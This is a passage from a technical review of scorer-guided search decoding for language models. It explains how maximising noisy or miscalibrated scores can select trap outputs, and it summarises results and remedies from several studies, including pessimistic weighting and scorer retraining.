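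Taking the highest of many noisy scores can cause a similar problem in text, even though text has no opponent. Suppose every ending after A passes and every ending after B fails, but a scorer misjudges any text 10 per cent of the time, independently. If the decoder scores A and B directly and breaks ties at random, it picks A 90 per cent of the time. If it instead scores ten continuations of each and takes the highest score, at least one continuation of B wrongly passes 65 per cent of the time. This produces a tie, so the decoder picks A only 67 per cent of the time. With 100 continuations of each, it picks A about 50 per cent of the time.

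Averaging the ten scores instead would make a wrong choice extremely rare, because independent errors cancel in an average, whereas taking the maximum selects for them. Neighboring positions in Nau's games had unrelated values, and the pathology fades when neighbors have similar values, as they usually do in chess. Continuing the text to its end also avoids the problem if the outcome evaluator is reliable.

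### Lookahead added to sequential Monte Carlo

*Sampling for Quality*, published in April 2026 by researchers at LinkedIn, tests lookahead on top of an existing reward. The baseline is sequential Monte Carlo, which develops many drafts and copies the ones with better scores. After copying, the new method tries to repair each low-scoring duplicate. It writes an alternative last block, continues both versions a little way and estimates how well each is likely to turn out. It then accepts the alternative with a probability that depends on how the two compare. This is called a Metropolis–Hastings step.

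The paper also proves when lookahead should improve a draft's weight. Ignoring the future causes an error that depends on what the future would have contributed, while estimating it from J rollouts causes an error that shrinks as 1/J. A factor common to all drafts cancels when the decoder copies them, so the estimate helps most when the drafts' prospects differ widely. If half the drafts succeed with probability 0.2 and half with 0.8, these probabilities have a variance of 0.09. One rollout has a variance of 0.16, so the average of two has a variance of 0.08, which is below the variance between drafts. If the success probabilities are 0.475 and 0.525, it takes about 400 rollouts to bring the variance of the average down to the variance between drafts.

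The experiments used 16 drafts and two rollouts per estimate. The table compares the baseline with the full method, both using the same reward, on HumanEval (programming problems), MATH500, and GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions).

| Model | HumanEval (%) | MATH500 (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.7 → 87.8 | 71.0 → 79.0 | 32.3 → 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 75.0 → 85.4 | 75.6 → 78.2 | 38.4 → 42.4 |
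| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 62.8 → 78.1 | 51.6 → 60.4 | 38.8 → 42.4 |

Every entry improves, with the largest gains on HumanEval, at 9.1 to 15.3 points. The reward there came from running unit tests, with a smaller amount for correct syntax. A half-written function will usually fail its tests however promising it is, so lookahead probably helps by finishing enough of the program to test it. On GPQA, simple low-temperature sampling from DeepSeek-Math-7B did better than the method, scoring 43.0 per cent.

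The two methods in the table use the same reward, so a better scorer can't explain the gain, but they don't use equal computation. With two attempts at repair, each low-scored duplicate requires two new blocks and eight continuations. To check whether the extra text explained the gain, the researchers varied the number of drafts from 2 to 128 on 82 HumanEval problems with Qwen2.5-7B. The baseline reached about 73 per cent and stopped improving after 16 drafts. The full method reached 94 per cent at about 144,000 tokens per problem, so generating more drafts alone doesn't reproduce the result.

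The comparison still doesn't isolate lookahead, because the baseline also lacks the repair step. Replacing copies of weak drafts with new text could help even if the decoder judged the new text by its current score. The paper derives that version of the step but doesn't report results for it.

The comparison with best-of-N is less informative. On HumanEval with Qwen2.5-7B, best-of-N scored 60.9 per cent, but it ranked programs by their probability under the language model, while the new method could run tests. A developer who has tests could have the model write 16 complete programs and keep one that passes, without scoring any prefixes. The paper doesn't report that baseline or specify whether the tests that guided the search also graded the final programs.

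## What happens when search selects hard on the score

A decoder with more computation can compare more candidates at every step, which should help if the scorer is reasonably accurate. But a prefix can have the highest score because it is good or because an error inflated its score, and the second reason matters more as the number of candidates grows.

### Why the winner is overrated

Suppose N sibling prefixes all have a true success probability of 0.5, and the scorer adds to each an independent normal error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The decoder picks the sibling with the highest score, which is the one with the largest error. Its score is too high by an average of 0.10 for N = 4, 0.18 for N = 16 and 0.23 for N = 64. The choice does no harm, since the siblings are equally good. But a stopping rule that relied on the winning score would overestimate the success probability,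 because that score averages 0.73 for N = 64.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, approximate the overrating as σ√(2 log N), where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. This is a little high for small N, at 0.29 for N = 64. They suggest subtracting an estimate of the overrating from the winning score, but haven't tested this. Subtracting the same amount from every candidate in a pool leaves their order unchanged, so the correction could improve a stopping rule but wouldn't change which prefix is chosen.

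They also derive a largest useful number of candidates. If one candidate is right and its value exceeds the others' by Δ, the limit is

1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²),

and they expect search to do harm beyond it. That goes too far. With Δ = σ, the limit is 2.6 candidates. Yet with 16 candidates the right one still gets the top score 26 per cent of the time, while a random choice would find it 6 per cent of the time. If errors are independent, normal and equally spread, a higher score always indicates a higher expected value, so comparing more candidates can't lower the expected quality of the winner.

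Search does harm when the scorer makes much larger errors on some kinds of text than on others. Suppose 1 per cent of the base model's continuations are traps, which always fail but get a score of 1. Every other continuation gets a score equal to its true probability of success, which is 0.6 for half of them and 0.4 for the other half.

| Candidates compared | Chance of picking a trap | Chance of success |
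|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.56 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.51 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.32 |

With 64 candidates, the decoder does much worse than the unsteered model, even though the scorer is exactly right on 99 per cent of the base model's text.

### Away from the training data

A search makes this kind of choice many times. With 16 candidates per step, it has only a 20 per cent chance of getting through ten steps without picking a trap. The text also drifts from what the base model would write. Keeping the best of 16 can add up to 1.8 to the KL divergence at each step, or up to 18 over ten steps. At a divergence of 18, a typical steered response is tens of millions of times more likely under steering than under the base model.

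A scorer calibrated on base-model text can lose its calibration as a search repeatedly selects on its scores. Suppose that among base-model prefixes scored 0.9, 99 in 100 are sound and succeed 91 per cent of the time. The other one is hollow, with steps that restate the problem in confident language, and succeeds 10 per cent of the time. The group as a whole succeeds 90 per cent of the time, which matches its score. Suppose also that each selection drops half of the sound prefixes because their scores dip at a difficult step. Hollow prefixes contain no difficult steps, so they keep their 0.9 and survive. After five selections, hollow prefixes make up 24 per cent of the survivors, and the success rate is 71 per cent. After ten, they make up 91 per cent, and the success rate is 17 per cent, although all the survivors still score 0.9.

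In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that some solutions produced by search ended in repetitive steps with little information, and others were only one or two steps long. They also tried a process reward model trained on labelled GPT-4 solutions and found that even best-of-N could exploit it. They suspect this was because solutions from their own model, a version of PaLM 2, were too different from GPT-4's.

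### Where wider search stopped helping

Snell and colleagues trained a process reward model on rollouts from their own language model and used it on 500 competition mathematics problems, with budgets of up to 256 solutions. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets but often did worse at large ones. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the language model solved them unaided. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On the next two, beam search consistently did better than best-of-N, and on the hardest level nothing helped much. Both methods used the same reward model to choose the final answer, so the decline on easy problems probably came from selecting among unfinished solutions.

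Choosing the best method for each difficulty level nearly matched best-of-N with a quarter of the computation. That figure excludes the computation used to measure difficulty, which required 2,048 samples per problem.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with plain repeated sampling. It measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. The table shows beam search's coverage minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for a 7-billion-parameter model and a scorer that predicts success. In the last column, neither the model nor the scorer had trained on level 5 problems.

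| Finished solutions | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 3 | Level 5 (hardest) | Level 5, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |

The search had the advantage of eight candidate steps for every path it kept, and still lost badly at 32 solutions.

Yu and colleagues find that search does the most harm on hard problems, while Snell and colleagues find the most harm on easy ones, possibly because they measure different things. Yu and colleagues measured coverage. Solutions from a beam search often share an opening, so 32 of them contain fewer independent attempts than 32 separate samples. This lowers coverage most on hard problems, where success depends on trying many approaches. Snell and colleagues measured the accuracy of one chosen answer, which extra attempts improve only if the scorer can identify the correct one.

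To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues sampled completions of the candidates at each step. In 77 to 89 per cent of failed searches, the decoder had at some step discarded every candidate that could still lead to the right answer. These figures probably overstate how many failures the scorer caused, because a candidate counted as viable if any of its 4 or 16 sampled completions (depending on the problem set) succeeded. It is often reasonable to drop a candidate that succeeds one time in 16.

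In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested several search methods on 23 sets of math problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its process reward model.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% |
| Beam search, 4 prefixes kept | 71.8% |
| Best of 6 candidates at each step | 71.6% |
| Best of 20 candidates at each step | 71.2% |
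| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Always expanding the highest-scored prefix | 46.0% |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search, which averages the scores of finished rollouts, did not perform significantly differently from best-of-8 but generated many more tokens. Increasing the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20 did not help. Cinquin and colleagues also designed a method that keeps sampling steps until a higher score would no longer justify more sampling, and it did significantly worse than best-of-8. At least one of the eight samples was correct on 79.8 per cent of problems, so better selection among them could have raised accuracy by up to seven percentage points.

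They also report that the correlation between score and correctness falls from about 0.5 near the end of a solution to 0.37 ten steps earlier, and take this as a sign that early scores are unreliable. Part of the fall is unavoidable, since even the best possible forecast correlates less with the outcome when more of the solution remains to be written.

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) tested how accurate a scorer must be for tree search to do better than ranking finished programs. They used an artificial scorer that gave the right score with a chosen probability and the reverse otherwise. On database queries and grade-school mathematics, tree search did worse than ranking when that probability was 80 per cent or less. It did better at about 90 per cent, but was 10 to 20 times slower. The 90 per cent figure is specific to their search, which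 completes each partial program in several ways, scores the completed versions and gives the partial program the highest of those scores. The artificial scorer's errors were also random, whereas a real scorer may repeat the same mistake on every similar candidate. GPT-4-Turbo, one of the real scorers they tested, identified the correct program in a pair 94 per cent of the time for mathematics but only 76 per cent for database queries.

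Dalal and colleagues changed only the scorer. They ran beam search with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, keeping up to four drafts and extending each in four ways. With a process reward model, accuracy rose by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points compared with no search. When the search ranked drafts by their probability under the language model itself, accuracy changed by +0.1, −5.4 and −3.9 points. The two falls are no more than about one and a half standard errors, so chance may explain part of them, but there is no sign of a benefit.

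The problem also occurs in newer models. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that as the beam widened, accuracy levelled off or fell for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B and fell steadily for several other models. Wide search can still work, as it did for Wang and colleagues with a budget of 256 solutions and a scorer matched to the model it steered.

### When the outcome score itself is wrong

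A search can also return a bad output because it succeeds in finding the one with the highest score. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) studied a system that translates English into German and is supposed to output the most probable translation. Adding a word can only lower a translation's probability, so a search can safely discard any prefix that is already less probable than a finished translation. They used this rule to find the most probable translation of each of 2,169 sentences.

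| Search | Translation quality (BLEU) | Most probable translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely word each time | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 prefixes kept | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. This can happen because good translations, though far more probable in total, share that probability among many wordings. If each word of a good 20-word translation has a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. An empty translation with a probability of 0.001 is more probable than that, even though a sampler would produce it only about once in a thousand attempts.

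No prefix scorer can fix this, because a perfect one would lead the decoder to the empty translation. Stahlberg and Byrne tried changing the objective instead. When they required a minimum length, exact search favored translations not much longer than the minimum. Dividing the log-probability by length fixed the lengths, but on the sentences they could test, exact search with this correction still scored slightly below ordinary beam search without it (36.4 against 37.0). *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2021) describes a more thorough change, a decision rule that looks for a translation similar to many other probable ones, whereas an empty translation resembles none of them.

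A developer can tell whether the outcome score or the prefix scorer is at fault by tracking the outcome score of finished text as the search widens. If that score keeps rising while the text gets worse according to people or an answer key, as in the best-of-N results in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), the outcome score is at fault. If it falls while prefix scores rise, the prefix scorer is at fault.

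### What the remedies give up

The simplest remedy is to sample with the usual exponential weights, exp(score/β), instead of taking the maximum. In the trap example, the best setting is β ≈ 0.4. The decoder then picks a trap 3 per cent of the time, however many candidates it draws. But the chance of success is 0.51, less than the 0.56 from keeping the best of four. Exponential weights favor a trap over a good continuation more strongly than they favor a good continuation over a poor one.

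Yu and colleagues tested sampling on individual selection steps, where the search kept 8 of 64 candidates. Sampling kept at least one viable candidate more often than keeping the top eight did. The share of steps where this happened rose by about 2 percentage points on grade-school problems and by up to 12 on unfamiliar ones. On the hardest unfamiliar problems, the best setting nearly ignored the scores. This is only limited evidence against the scorer, because random choice does well on this measure. If a quarter of the candidates are viable, eight random picks include at least one of them about 90 per cent of the time. The test also doesn't show how many more problems the full search would have solved.

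Limiting a decoder's distance from the base model protects against traps that the base model rarely writes, however high they score. If traps have a base probability of 1 per cent, a decoder whose output stays within a KL divergence of 0.1 can produce them at most 8 per cent of the time. With a limit of 1, the maximum rises to 36 per cent. However, the limit equally restricts excellent responses with a base probability of 1 per cent.

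Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose a limit that is harder to exploit. They penalise a different measure of distance, the χ² divergence, which changes the weight on each response from an exponential to

max(0, (score − λ)/β),

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The weight now grows only in proportion to the score. They call this pessimism, because it guards against the possibility that a rare response with a high score is overrated. In the trap example with β = 0.105, λ is 0.4. Good continuations get a weight of 1.9, poor ones 0 and traps 5.7. Traps then make up 6 per cent of the output, and the chance of success is 0.57.

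Their theorems show why this is safer than best-of-N. Let ε² be the scorer's mean squared error on the base model's responses. The bound on best-of-N's shortfall includes a term √(N · ε²), where N is the number of candidates, and they construct problems where the loss does grow this way. With pessimism and the right β, the shortfall is at most a constant times √(C · ε²), where C measures how far the best policy departs from the base model. This guarantee does not weaken as more samples are drawn. In their experiments on grade-school mathematics, best-of-N improved and then declined as N grew, while the pessimistic method's accuracy did not fall.

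The best β depends on C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know, and a smaller β requires more samples. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) objects that the method is too conservative in practice and rejects better responses that are only slightly unusual. The theorem covers only a single choice among finished responses. A decoder that applied the rule at every block would need an accurate scorer at each prefix it reached, including prefixes far from ordinary base-model text.

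Another approach is to estimate how uncertain each score is. *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) gives its scorer ten slightly different output layers, which should disagree most on unfamiliar text. For each prefix it keeps, the decoder combines the layers with new random weights and takes the candidate that scores highest. A familiar prefix gets nearly the same score on every draw, while an unfamiliar prefix's score varies, so it is selected on some draws and not others. The table shows coverage on grade-school problems.

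| Finished solutions | Repeated sampling | Ordinary search | Uncertainty-aware search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 75.4% | 67.8% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 85.8% | 90.5% |

The method lost almost eight points when the search kept one path. At 16 solutions, it did much better than ordinary search but only matched sampling without a scorer. It helped little on competition problems, where the scorer was already poor. Adding an uncertainty bonus to each score did worse than ignoring uncertainty, as one would expect if the most uncertain prefixes are also the most likely to be overrated. Ranking prefixes by a low percentile, such as the one Park and colleagues use to set budgets, would have the opposite bias and drop good but unusual ideas.

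The last remedy is the iterative training described earlier, which retrains the scorer on steered text, as in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025). In the trap example, 10,000 continuations from the base model contain about 100 traps, while 10,000 that each scored highest among 16 candidates contain about 1,500. Each trap is labelled as a failure, so the scorer should soon learn to give them low scores. But if another kind of trap occurs once in 1,000 continuations, a decoder that compares 64 candidates will then pick it 6 per cent of the time, so each round of retraining leaves rarer mistakes for the next to correct.

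Each round also requires new outcome labels and fits the scorer to one decoder at one strength of steering. As a compromise, Wang and colleagues recommend collecting prefixes from several models but having the model that will be steered complete them. If the language model is still training, its text changes even without steering. *Improving Math Reasoning through Value-guided Informative Search* (2026) kept its scorer fixed during such training and warns that the scores can become stale. It suggests checking how well the scorer ranks candidates and retraining it when the ranking stops improving, but not so often that the updates destabilize the search. Retraining depends on correct outcome labels, so if translations are labeled by their probability, every round will train the scorer to favor the empty translation.
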